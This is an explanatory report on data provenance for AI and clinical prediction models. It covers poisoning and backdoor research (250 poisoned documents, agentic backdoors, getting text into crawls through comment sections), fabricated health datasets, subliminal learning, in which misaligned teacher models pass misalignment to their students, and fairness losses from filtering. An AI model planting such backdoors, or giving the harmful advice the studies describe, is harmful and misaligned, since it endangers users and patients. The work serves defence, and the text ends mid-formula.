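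The defence is a simple provenance record. The maintainer publishes the hash of every image along with its address, and the download software discards any image whose hash doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets adopted this after the researchers contacted them.

Strict checking can discard much of a dataset, though. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners often resize and re-encode pictures, and a mismatched hash doesn't show whether the change was routine or an attack. A user who insisted on a match would have lost about 62 per cent of the images still available.

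The hashes also have to cover the data itself, and somebody has to check them. The publishers of LAION-5B had hashed the images' addresses and captions but not the images. Two older datasets of faces did include image hashes, but researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them.

### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data. This implied that larger models are safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.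 They gave most of the larger models proportionally more text and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, which the team chose because it is easy to measure during training.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. If the attack had needed 0.1 per cent, the share assumed in earlier work, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The team also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the number of clean ones in fine-tuning, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. An auditor therefore can't ignore a data source because it is small, and a record that lists only the main sources may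 omit the poisoned one.

Producing gibberish is very different from taking a dangerous action, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The evidence since then is mixed.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on web text, 0.1 per cent of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary work, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest. A rarer trigger worked on only 10.5 per cent of prompts in the largest model, and this fell to 1.4 per cent in a single training run with 2,500 poisoned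 documents. On normal tasks, the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones and almost never produced the command, so an ordinary test of ability would not have detected the poisoning.

Other experiments suggest that later training can help. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on people's preferences between answers switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent. The larger models lost more of the effect in this study, but in the experiment by Hu and colleagues the backdoor was strongest in the largest model. The two teams planted different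 behaviours and used different later training, which may explain the contrast. Until the reason is known, an auditor shouldn't assume that clean fine-tuning has repaired a poisoned base model.

Graf and colleagues also simulated posting comments on other people's websites to estimate how easily a stranger could get text into a training set. Of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text for language models, 3.4 per cent had a comment section. About 71.9 per cent of the simulated comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the usual filters. Together, these rates mean that an attempt to comment on a page would succeed in adding text to the training set about 0.13 per cent of the time. An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is a lot to do by hand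 but not with a program.

Unwanted text has already reached FineWeb, a widely used training corpus built from the archive. Website owners use a tool called Nepenthes to trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The archive captured 53 of these pages in 2025, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that one of them is in FineWeb. One page of filler does no harm, but the quality filters did not stop it. The researchers could trace the page to its source because FineWeb includes a small piece of provenance, the time of capture, which matched the archive's to the second.

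### The Microsoft design

The hashes that Carlini and colleagues recommend protect one step, between the listing of an image and its download. Two years earlier, three researchers at Microsoft had proposed a system that would protect every step from dataset to finished model. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, the central element is a manifest, a signed file that contains the hashes of a dataset, program or model along with facts about it. Applied to the hospital example, the system would work like this:

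1. The contractor computes hashes of the 92,000 cleaned records and their labels, puts them in a manifest and signs it. A certificate ties the signing key to the contractor's name. For a very large dataset, the contractor can hash each block separately, so that the vendor can check the blocks in parallel or as they arrive.
2. The makers of the base model and the training software create manifests for their own files.
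3. Each of them stores the manifest with the file or uploads it to a shared service. The service also enters uploaded manifests, or their hashes, in a ledger that preserves the order in which they arrived.
4. Before training, the vendor verifies the signatures and recomputes the hashes. Training begins only if everything matches.
5. After training, the vendor creates a manifest for the new model. It includes pointers back to the manifests of the base model and the patient records.
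6. The clinic checks the model against its manifest before using it, and can follow the pointers back to the original parts.

The order of entries in the ledger matters because a signature's date comes from the signer's own clock, which a dishonest signer can set to any time.

The Microsoft researchers contrast their system with statistical methods that look for signs of poison in the data or the model. Those methods sometimes miss poison and sometimes flag clean data. A hash comparison reveals any change made after signing, even if the altered records look normal. This advantage has become more important as poison has become harder to spot. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, created poisoned data that survived eleven defences applied to the dataset, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Knowing exactly how the attacker had inserted the poison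 did not help to filter it out. If someone had added that data to the contractor's file after the contractor signed it, the vendor's hash check would have revealed the change.

The design has had less testing than the attacks it is meant to stop. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* describes a working web service but no experiment in which anyone tried to defeat it. An earlier version of the paper also assumes that the computers, the service, the ledger and the certificates are all secure. That leaves out a contractor's employee who alters records before the company signs them, and a vendor who trains on the right data with the right code but tampers with the random numbers, as in the theorem on undetectable backdoors.

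### Log4Shell and the search for affected software

If an attack gets past these checks, or predates them, someone has to find out how far it has spread. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare this task to Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in Log4j, a free component that millions of Java programs and devices used to keep logs. The flaw let an attacker run code on someone else's computer by typing a short piece of text into a web form.

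Engineers could repair Log4j, but companies struggled to work out which of their programs contained it. Programs are built from components that have components of their own, and Log4j was sometimes twelve layers down. In some cases, the developers of each component had to update it before the component in the layer above could use the repaired version.

A model has the same kind of dependencies as other software, plus its training data and often a base model. Tracing a base model is in one respect harder than tracing a software library. A company could scan its computers for copies of Log4j, but fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the base model's hash won't match any part of the new file. Without a record of what the developers built the model from, a security team may have no quick way to tell that it descends from a compromised one.

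The main argument in Google's paper for keeping signed provenance for every model and dataset is that, after an attack on a training platform, a company could use the records to identify which models to examine and retrain, instead of suspecting all of them. Google acknowledges in the paper that, in 2024, its records of training data did not yet protect the data against tampering, and that its engineers had found it difficult to add provenance to existing training workflows.

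### Tracing a compromised base model

Suppose the maker of the base model in the hospital example discovers that an intruder planted a backdoor in it. The vendor and the clinic need to know, but they are probably not the only ones. Imagine that the vendor sold its fine-tuned model to 30 clinics, that a reseller quantized it and supplied 12 more, and that a second company fine-tuned the same base model for another 20:

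```
base model (compromised)
   |
   +-- vendor's fine-tuned model ------- 30 clinics
   |      |
   |      +-- reseller's quantized copy -- 12 clinics
   |
   +-- second company's model ---------- 20 clinics
```

An investigator with all the records would start with the hash of the base model and search for every artifact that lists it as an input. That search finds the vendor's model and the second company's. Searching again with the hashes of those two models finds the reseller's copy, and a third search finds nothing new. The investigator has now identified three affected models and has 62 clinics to warn.

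The method depends on having the records in one searchable place. In the Microsoft design, the pointers lead from a new model back to its sources. The maker of the base model can't find its descendants from its own manifest, because it signed that manifest before they existed. One missing entry can also hide everything below it. If the reseller kept no record of the quantization, its 12 clinics would have a file with an unfamiliar hash and no link to the vendor, and nobody would know to call them.

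Good records can also rule models out. If the intruder replaced the file on the model hub in March and the second company had downloaded the original in February, the hash in that company's record would match the clean version, and the investigator would know that the replacement hadn't affected its 20 clinics. If the record contained only the name of the base model, the investigator would have to warn them anyway.

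Neither the contractor nor the hospital network has an affected model as a result of its part in the work. The hospital network might still want to know, because the vendor trained the model on its patients' records and, as Google points out, a tampered model could leak data.

A model on the investigator's list may be harmless. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that, similarly, an ordinary program may contain a vulnerable component but never run the faulty part. Even so, the vendor's safest course would be to repeat the fine-tuning on a clean base model, which is possible only if it kept the 92,000 records, the code and the settings.

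### Accurate records of bad data

**A provenance record can correctly prove where data came from even if the data is poisoned.** This is the main objection to relying on records for security, and it is correct but limited. If someone poisoned the patient records before the contractor received them, the contractor would hash and sign the poisoned records, and every later check would succeed.

Wikipedia regularly publishes snapshots of its articles, which many developers use as training data. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of the English articles in this way. They did not account for obstacles such as limits on the number of edits. Checking the snapshot's hash would not reveal the malicious edits, because the hash would match.

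A fuller history would help, however. Wikipedia's log of every edit and reversal gives some indication of which parts of a snapshot to trust, whereas the hash shows only that the file is the one Wikipedia published. With that log, Wikipedia's staff could hold back each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that volunteers reverse about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day.

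Records can also narrow down where data was poisoned. If an investigator finds altered diagnoses among the 92,000 records, they can look up the same patients in the original 100,000. If the diagnoses are correct there, someone changed them during or after the cleaning. If they are already wrong, the contractor is probably not to blame. This works because only a few organisations handled the data and each can be identified.

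Text from the open web has millions of authors, most of them anonymous, so its provenance is much less useful for deciding whether to trust it. Hu and colleagues suggest favouring trusted sources and giving anonymous text less weight. But they acknowledge that filtering is difficult because so little poison is enough that a filter would have to catch nearly all of it. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, which does not depend on provenance. For web text, provenance records are more useful after someone has discovered the poison. If a site turns out to have been planting it, a developer who kept the address and capture time of every page can find out which models trained on that site's pages.

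## What the history shows about safety

Safety, unlike security, also covers harm that nobody intended. If a stroke calculator underestimates the risk to a patient who needs treatment, the harm to the patient is the same whether the cause was a careless download or deliberate poisoning.

A hash can confirm that a dataset is the file its publisher released, but not that the patients in it exist. To check that the patients are real, an auditor needs the earliest entries in the provenance record, which show who measured them, where, when and why.

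### Two health datasets of unknown origin

A clinical prediction model uses facts such as age and blood sugar to estimate the chance that a patient has or will develop a disease. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examined two large Kaggle datasets, one about stroke and one about diabetes, that many researchers have used to build such models. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student, had been looking for data for his own research and could not find out where these datasets came from.

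The team checked the documentation of both datasets against nine items about the data's origin from TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for researchers who publish clinical prediction models. Both datasets scored 0 out of 9, according to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026), where Gibson works. Neither came with any information on when, where, why or how the data was collected.

The data themselves also looked odd, with thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. Real medical records usually have gaps, because doctors don't order every test for every patient. The team came to suspect that someone had fabricated the data, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup* (2026). The published study concludes more cautiously that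 nobody can verify that either dataset is authentic.

Gibson and colleagues then found 125 peer-reviewed studies of prediction models built on one of the two datasets. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice. One model was cited in a patent for a medical device, and 86 review articles cited the models. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* adds that the studies came from 32 countries and that developers had built another 11 models into tools for computers or phones. Two of these tools, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when Gibson and colleagues' study came out. About 67 per cent of the stroke papers and 80 per cent of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations.

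### How researchers filled the gap

Some researchers supplied their own origin for the stroke data. Two papers attributed it to clinics in Bangladesh. Others named clinical volunteers, electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, or "prestigious healthcare organizations" such as the World Health Organization. Adrian Barnett, a statistician on Gibson's team, told Retraction Watch that most of these authors were "clearly lying", since they gave different sources for the same data. Some may have repeated a guess they had read elsewhere. An auditor who read only one of the papers would have found a plausible origin and had little reason to doubt it, because the conflict appears only when someone compares several papers that used the same file.

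When the team raised concerns about one paper in *Scientific Reports*, an author replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026 and had retracted three such papers by May, each because the authors could not provide information about the provenance or accuracy of their data. The journal did not have to show that any particular prediction was wrong. By July, journals had retracted seven articles, according to QUT.

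Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on its users to describe the datasets they upload. It called synthetic data "entirely legitimate" on the site but said "these datasets" were for benchmarking and development, not for use as primary evidence in medical research or decisions. The two datasets did not break its terms of service, so it left them up.

Kaggle has a point about benchmarking, since a programmer who wants to compare two algorithms may not need data from real patients. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* shows how researchers can use such data openly. The researchers say they cannot tell whether their 1,000 records come from real patients, and they present the work only as a test of methods. But a hospital can't tell that a model was built only to test methods if the dataset's page doesn't say whether the data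 are synthetic, or if the papers built on it describe the rows as patients.

Kaggle did remove a third dataset, which held photographs of faces that supposedly showed strokes. A paper in *Scientific Reports* had used such photographs to train a model for detecting strokes in real time. Many of the pictures in fact showed Bell's palsy, which also makes the face droop, and others showed celebrities, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. Barnett used a reverse image search to match four photographs to an article in a Canadian dental journal, and prompted the journal to complain. Kaggle then took the dataset down for copyright infringement, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026). Evidence of who owned the pictures had more effect than the complaint that they were medically useless.

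### What is known about harm to patients

Gibson and colleagues tracked papers and patents but did not follow patients, so their study does not show that any of these models harmed anyone. They warn that poor predictions can lead doctors to withhold treatment that patients need or to give treatment that they don't. Retraction Watch's examples of clinical use come from the papers themselves. In one, the researchers wrote that a hospital in Indonesia would use the model, in another that their model had correctly diagnosed a stroke, and in a third that they were deploying theirs at a local heart clinic. It is unknown how many patients these models affected or whether doctors acted on their predictions. Gibson's team found no policy document that cited any of the studies.

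The study also can't show how common the problem is, because the team picked two datasets it already knew had no documented origin. Gibson has begun a follow-up study to measure this.

The history does show how far a gap in the record can spread. Barnett describes the 86 reviews as having a "laundering effect", because readers of a review seldom go back to the data behind each study. A review can also make one source look like many. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* drew on ten articles that used Kaggle data. If several of those articles used the same file, their agreement would reflect the file more than stroke patients. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of kidney disease models, records whether each study had its own patients or reused a public dataset, so that repeated tests on one dataset do not count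 as independent confirmation.

### Merged datasets and COVID-19 scans

Real patients can cause trouble too, if nobody knows how many times each one appears. In 2021, Michael Roberts and colleagues published a review in *Nature Machine Intelligence* of models that detected COVID-19, or predicted its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. They examined 62 papers in detail and judged that none of the models was fit for clinical use. Among the causes were what they called "Frankenstein datasets", which people had assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. A researcher could download two of these, train on one and test on the other, without knowing that they shared patients:

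```
dataset A ------------------------------> training data
    |
    +--> dataset B (A plus other scans,
         released under a new name) ----> test data
```

Suppose, for example, that the test data contain 1,000 scans, of which 300 are also in the training data. The model has memorised those 300 and gets them all right. It gets 70 per cent of the other 700 right, which is 490. Its measured accuracy is 790 out of 1,000, or 79 per cent, although it would be right for only 70 per cent of new patients.

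Duplicates within a single dataset, like those in the stroke and diabetes data, have the same effect. Researchers often pick 80 per cent of the rows at random for training and keep the rest for testing. If a row in the test set has one duplicate, there is about an 80 per cent chance that the model trained on that duplicate.

Roberts and colleagues also noticed that some researchers took their healthy or pneumonia scans from a dataset of small children, while their COVID-19 patients were adults. A model could do well on such data by telling children from adults. An auditor could detect this problem from a record of the patients' ages and the scans' sources, but not from a table of accuracy figures.

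Later researchers have tried to avoid these mistakes, but missing records limit what they can do. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs for Differentiating COVID-19* describes a model built from four public datasets on Kaggle. The researchers screened about 10,000 images and removed duplicates and scans of children. They wanted to keep each patient's scans together in either the training or the test data, but some of the datasets lacked complete patient identifiers. They had to split those datasets by image, and they warn that true separation of patients "cannot be guaranteed".

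People still merge datasets. *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* (Elzeki, 2026) combines three Kaggle datasets on stroke, heart disease and cardiovascular conditions into one set of 143,960 patient records. Anyone who trains a model on the merged set and tests it on one of the originals will repeat the mistake of testing on training data. To prevent this, the provenance record has to include the source of each row. With only a list of sources, someone could spot a possible overlap but not remove it.

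### Traits hidden in data from other models

In all these cases, someone who looked closely at the data could have found grounds for suspicion. That may not be true of data written by a language model. Developers often train one model on another's output, which is called distillation, and usually filter the output first to remove anything undesirable. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025; published in *Nature*, April 2026) showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that have no apparent connection with that trait.

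Their experiments followed the same steps each time:

1. Start with a base model, and give a copy of it some trait by prompting or fine-tuning. This copy is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher write data on an unrelated subject, such as sequences of numbers.
3. Filter out anything that refers to the trait. In the number experiments, only sequences in a strict format remained.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on what is left. This copy is the student.
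5. Ask the student questions that would reveal the trait, such as what its favourite animal is.

In one experiment, researchers told a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. In tests with various animals and trees, students named their teacher's favourite more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). This control matters because fine-tuning on numbers from any model might have changed a student's preferences.

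The same thing happened with misalignment, a tendency to act against the developers' intentions, for instance by giving harmful advice. A misaligned teacher produced misaligned students, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations such as 666. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and showed no sign of misalignment. The student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Cloud and colleagues could not reliably find the hidden traits in the data by reading many examples, and neither could the language models they asked to look for them.

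### Why a shared base model matters

The original experiments worked only when teacher and student started from the same base model or closely matched ones. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but had no such effect on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same saved state.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. In a simplified version, the base model has weights w, and the teacher has weights w + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. The student starts at w and learns to match the teacher's output on some input. Let J be the table that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes. Then, approximately:

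```
difference between the outputs of teacher and student = J·d
student's first training step                         = r·Jᵀ·J·d
overlap of that step with d                           = r·|J·d|²
```

Here r is the learning rate, a small positive number, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. Whatever the input is about, the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and it usually moves the student towards it. If the student had started from different weights, its outputs would differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait, and the guarantee would fail. The theorem covers only one small step, so it does not show how strong the effect will be after a full training run.

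Several teams have since tested whether traits can cross between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a teacher could improve the letter counting of a student from its own base model, merely by answering unrelated questions, but that a Nemotron student learned nothing from the same teacher. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) did find a small effect on a Llama student of a Qwen teacher that loved cats. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials on small models, and found transfer between models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size and architecture. In the same-model runs that beat every control, the effect was much larger:

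| Source | Trait | Same model | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Loving cats | Named cats in 57 to 80% of answers | Named cats in a few per cent of answers |
| *Beyond Owls* | Counting letters | Accuracy rose by 16.8 points | No gain |
| Tang and colleagues | Favourite animal | Median rise of 35.3 points (Pythia) | Median rise of 2.5 points (between Pythia and OLMo) |

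Preferences pass between different models more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a Gemma model answered everyday questions while favouring one of Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. The researchers removed every answer that mentioned the favoured subject, then every answer in which another language model, told exactly what to look for, detected any hint of it. Qwen and OLMo students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preferences. Some acquired a related preference instead, and students of the pro-Stalin teacher often came to favour Lenin. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern with colours, where a student could pick up a trait related to the teacher's. A tester who looked only for the teacher's own trait could miss a related one.

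Readers of *Subliminal Learning Across Models* disputed whether this was the same phenomenon, since the text still carried faint associations, such as "a thorny crown" in the Catholic data. One reader gave a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, a description of the experiment and 1,000 answers from each dataset. It identified New York and the United Kingdom, guessed Russia for Stalin, and missed the other two. So a strong enough model can detect some of this influence, although this one had been told that something was there.

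### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is too unstable to pass on traits dependably. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and vanished when they adjusted all the weights instead. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9 per cent when the test had no system prompt.

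Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect without LoRA, by adjusting all the weights of a small model, so it is not purely a product of LoRA. The effect's sensitivity to the prompt is harder to dismiss, but it is only partly reassuring to an auditor. A trait that appears only under certain prompts will do less damage, but a safety test could miss it if the test prompt differs from the one used at the clinic.

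The traits in most of these experiments were also very simple, as Cloud and colleagues acknowledge, and they were studied in laboratories rather than in products people use. The results give an auditor reason to ask about data from other models, but they don't justify rejecting all of it.

### Which model wrote the data

Suppose the vendor in the hospital example adds 20,000 invented patient notes to the 92,000 real records. A language model writes the notes, and doctors check every one for mistakes. If the model tends to play down symptoms, the doctors will remove the notes where it does. But if that model shares a base model with the one the vendor is training, the remaining notes might still pass on the tendency. An entry that read "20,000 synthetic notes, checked by doctors" would leave out which model wrote them, the fact the auditor needs most.

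A better entry would name the exact model and version that wrote the notes, the base model it came from, the prompts and the filters. An auditor could then test the note-writing model for unwanted traits before deciding what to look for in the vendor's model. If someone later found a fault in the note-writing model, its other users could find the models trained on its output, much as they would trace a compromised base model. The vendor could also reduce the risk by choosing a note-writing model from a different model family, though the experiments with ordinary text suggest that some risk would remain.

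How the model that writes the data (the teacher) was itself trained also affects what it passes on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer an animal using documents that praised it. When the praise came at the beginning of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about as biased but passed on much less of the bias. Testing a teacher therefore doesn't fully show what it will pass on. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version in *Nature*, concludes that safety evaluations may need to examine "the origins of models and training data" as well as behaviour.

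Auditors may not always need the training data to identify a trait that a model has acquired. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to do this from a student model's LoRA add-on, by comparing the add-on with directions that correspond to words in the base model. This could make up for a missing record of who wrote the training data, but the auditor would still need to know which base model the developer used and have a copy of it.

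### Whether good external validation makes origins irrelevant

External validation means testing a finished model on people whose data were not used to build it, preferably at other hospitals. Suppose that one of the stroke models in Gibson's study predicted strokes well in such a test on 3,000 real patients. It would then hardly matter that the training data might be invented, because a risk calculator only predicts risk and the test would have measured how well it does so. Gibson and colleagues say that models based solely on inauthentic or unreliable data should never directly inform decisions about patients. That rule would seem too strict for this model, although a model trained on invented patients would be unlikely to pass the test.

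Few stroke models have had a test of this kind, however, and its value depends on the history of the test data. If a model makes no dangerous errors on n independent patients, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of such errors is below roughly 3/n. For 3,000 patients, that is 1 in 1,000. If half of them were also in the training data, only 1,500 would count, and the limit would double to 1 in 500. An auditor who did not know about the overlap would still report 1 in 1,000. *From explainability to clinical actionability* warns that a model with a high score may still have hidden leakage of this sort, and describes checklists such as TRIPOD+AI as a way to find out "whether a model can be judged at all".

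External validation is also less conclusive for a language model, because the model can do far more than a test of its main task covers. A hospital might confirm that a model accurately summarises the notes of thousands of outside patients, yet learn nothing about the advice it gives when a patient asks a question. If the hospital knew that the training data came from a model with a record of giving harmful advice, it would know to test for harmful advice too, using the same system prompt that will be used with patients.

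## What the history shows about fairness

A model can perform well on thousands of outside patients overall and still perform poorly for a minority of them. An auditor checks for this by comparing the model's results across groups. The usual measures require only the model's outputs and some facts about the patients, but judging fairness may also require the model's history.

### Selection rates and error rates

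One common measure compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group that the model picks out for a loan, a job interview or extra care. RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, uses the standard name "demographic parity" for equal selection rates. Auditors also compare error rates. In medicine the worst error is often a false negative, an ill patient whom the model fails to flag. For two groups, A and B:

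```
equal selection rates:  P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B)
equal error rates:      P(not flagged | ill, A) = P(not flagged | ill, B)
```

A stricter version of equal error rates also requires the model to flag healthy patients by mistake equally often in both groups. These invented figures show how a model can pass on one measure and fail on the other:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
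| Ill | 200 | 300 |
| Flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged | 160 | 180 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 40% |

The selection rates are equal, but the model misses ill patients in group B twice as often. To calculate these rates, an auditor needs the model's decisions, each patient's group and a list of who turned out to be ill, but not the model itself. RBC Borealis points out that auditors can even test historical decisions this way, as New York City's yearly audits of hiring tools normally do.

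### Who can close a gap

The table doesn't show why the model misses so many ill patients in group B. The hospital network may have collected few records from that group, or the contractor may have deleted them. Doctors may have diagnosed the group less reliably, or the vendor may have trained the model badly.

In *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines*, Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2021) distinguish pre-existing bias, such as a group's under-representation in the original data, from technical bias, which data preparation adds. The distinction matters because different people have to fix each kind. In *SoK*, a survey of machine learning governance, Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) separate the roles of data collector, model builder and model owner. In the hospital example, only the network can collect more records, only someone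 who kept the deleted rows can restore them, and only the vendor can change the training. An auditor who measures the gap but doesn't know its cause can tell the clinic to stop using the model, but can't say how to repair it.

### The 8,000 deleted records

Suppose that 80,000 of the hospital network's 100,000 records come from group A and 20,000 from group B. The contractor deletes every row with a missing field. The rule doesn't mention either group, but it removes 2 per cent of A's records and 32 per cent of B's:

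| | Group A | Group B | Total | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 20.0% |
| Deleted | 1,600 | 6,400 | 8,000 | 80.0% |
| Kept | 78,400 | 13,600 | 92,000 | 14.8% |

Another network could serve a region where group B is smaller. It would have 92,000 patients, 13,600 of them from group B, all with complete records. The two networks could deliver identical files, so an auditor could not tell from the 92,000 rows alone whether a filter had removed a third of group B or the group had always been that small.

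An auditor could compare the dataset with the general population, which *humancompatible.detect* (2025) describes as the usual way to estimate bias. If the local census put group B at 20 per cent, the shortfall would be suspicious. But the census can't show whether group B's patients went missing before or after the contractor received the data, because hospital patients are not a random sample of the local population. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* explains that insurance and referrals affect who appears in the records, and that minorities who face barriers to care may not appear at all. A provenance record with the size of each group before and after cleaning would show when group B's patients went missing.

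The vendor could restore group B's share without knowing why it fell, by giving each of the group's 13,600 records a weight of about 1.44. That would correct the proportions but not recover the lost patients, who may differ from those who remain. Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Equiflow*, note that poorer patients are more likely to go to several hospitals and so have sparser records at each. A model trained only on complete records could be least accurate for these patients, however heavily it weights the rest of their group.

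### What real filters remove

Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, applied 19 common filters, one at a time, to four databases with about 12 million patients. Each filter kept only patients who met a condition, such as having a recorded address, at least one prescription or several years of visits. At Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, 16 of the 19 filters removed significantly more Black patients than white ones. In All of Us, an American research programme that recruits mainly from under-represented groups, the filters affected most groups similarly, so the harm depends on the database as well as the filter.

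With four million patients at Cedars-Sinai, even a small difference would be statistically significant, so the count of 16 filters doesn't show how large the differences were. The researchers did not train models on the filtered data to see how the losses affected predictions. They recommend publishing the size of each racial and ethnic group before and after filtering.

In a more extreme example, Ellen and colleagues followed intensive-care patients with sepsis through the selection steps of a study of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. The last step kept only patients with a troponin result, which reduced the sample from 17,161 to 1,094. An ordinary flow chart would have shown only this fall in the total. The number of Hispanic patients also fell, from 666 to 11 (3.9 to 1.0 per cent of the sample), while the white share rose from 78.0 to 85.3 per cent.

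Ellen and colleagues cite an analysis of 37 million emergency visits in which Hispanic patients' odds of a troponin test were only about 8 per cent lower than white patients'. Unequal testing on that scale could not have produced such a drop by itself. The count shows which step caused the drop, but someone would still have to investigate why so few Hispanic patients had a result.

Filling in missing values, known as imputation, can also be unfair. *Fairness without Imputation* (2021) shows that it can work better for some groups than for others. In a survey of students' parents that the paper examines, values were missing 6 to 7 per cent more often for under-represented minorities than for white and Asian students. Deleting rows with missing values can do harm even when every group's share stays the same, because those rows can be fairer than the rest. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019)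 found that they usually were. An auditor therefore needs to know the rule for handling missing values as well as the counts.

### Software that checks every step

Developers can automate the counting. *Data distribution debugging in machine learning pipelines* (2022) describes mlinspect, a free library that examines the script with which a developer prepares data. It works as follows:

1. The developer runs the existing script through mlinspect and names the groups to follow, such as age or race.
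2. The library intercepts the script's calls to pandas and scikit-learn, two widely used Python libraries, and builds a graph of the steps.
3. It attaches each patient's group to their row, and keeps it there even if the script later deletes that column.
4. After each step it counts the groups, and it warns the developer if any group's share has fallen by more than 30 per cent of its previous value.

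Keeping the group attached matters because scripts often delete the column that records it early on. In the team's demonstration, a script that predicts medical complications deletes the patients' ages and then keeps only certain counties. If older people are concentrated in some counties, the filter changes the mix of ages, but the table no longer has the ages needed to detect the change. The demonstration includes four other possible faults, such as a step that converts surnames into numbers using a ready-made list that may lack rare non-Western names.

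The contractor's filter would not trigger the warning. Group B's share fell from 20 to 14.8 per cent, which is a relative fall of 26 per cent. A separate check in mlinspect compares the groups' chances of deletion, and would show 32 per cent against 2. Ellen and colleagues' own library, Equiflow, would flag the filter too. It divides the change in a group's share by the typical spread of the data:

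```
                        0.200 − 0.148
difference = ------------------------------------- ≈ 0.14
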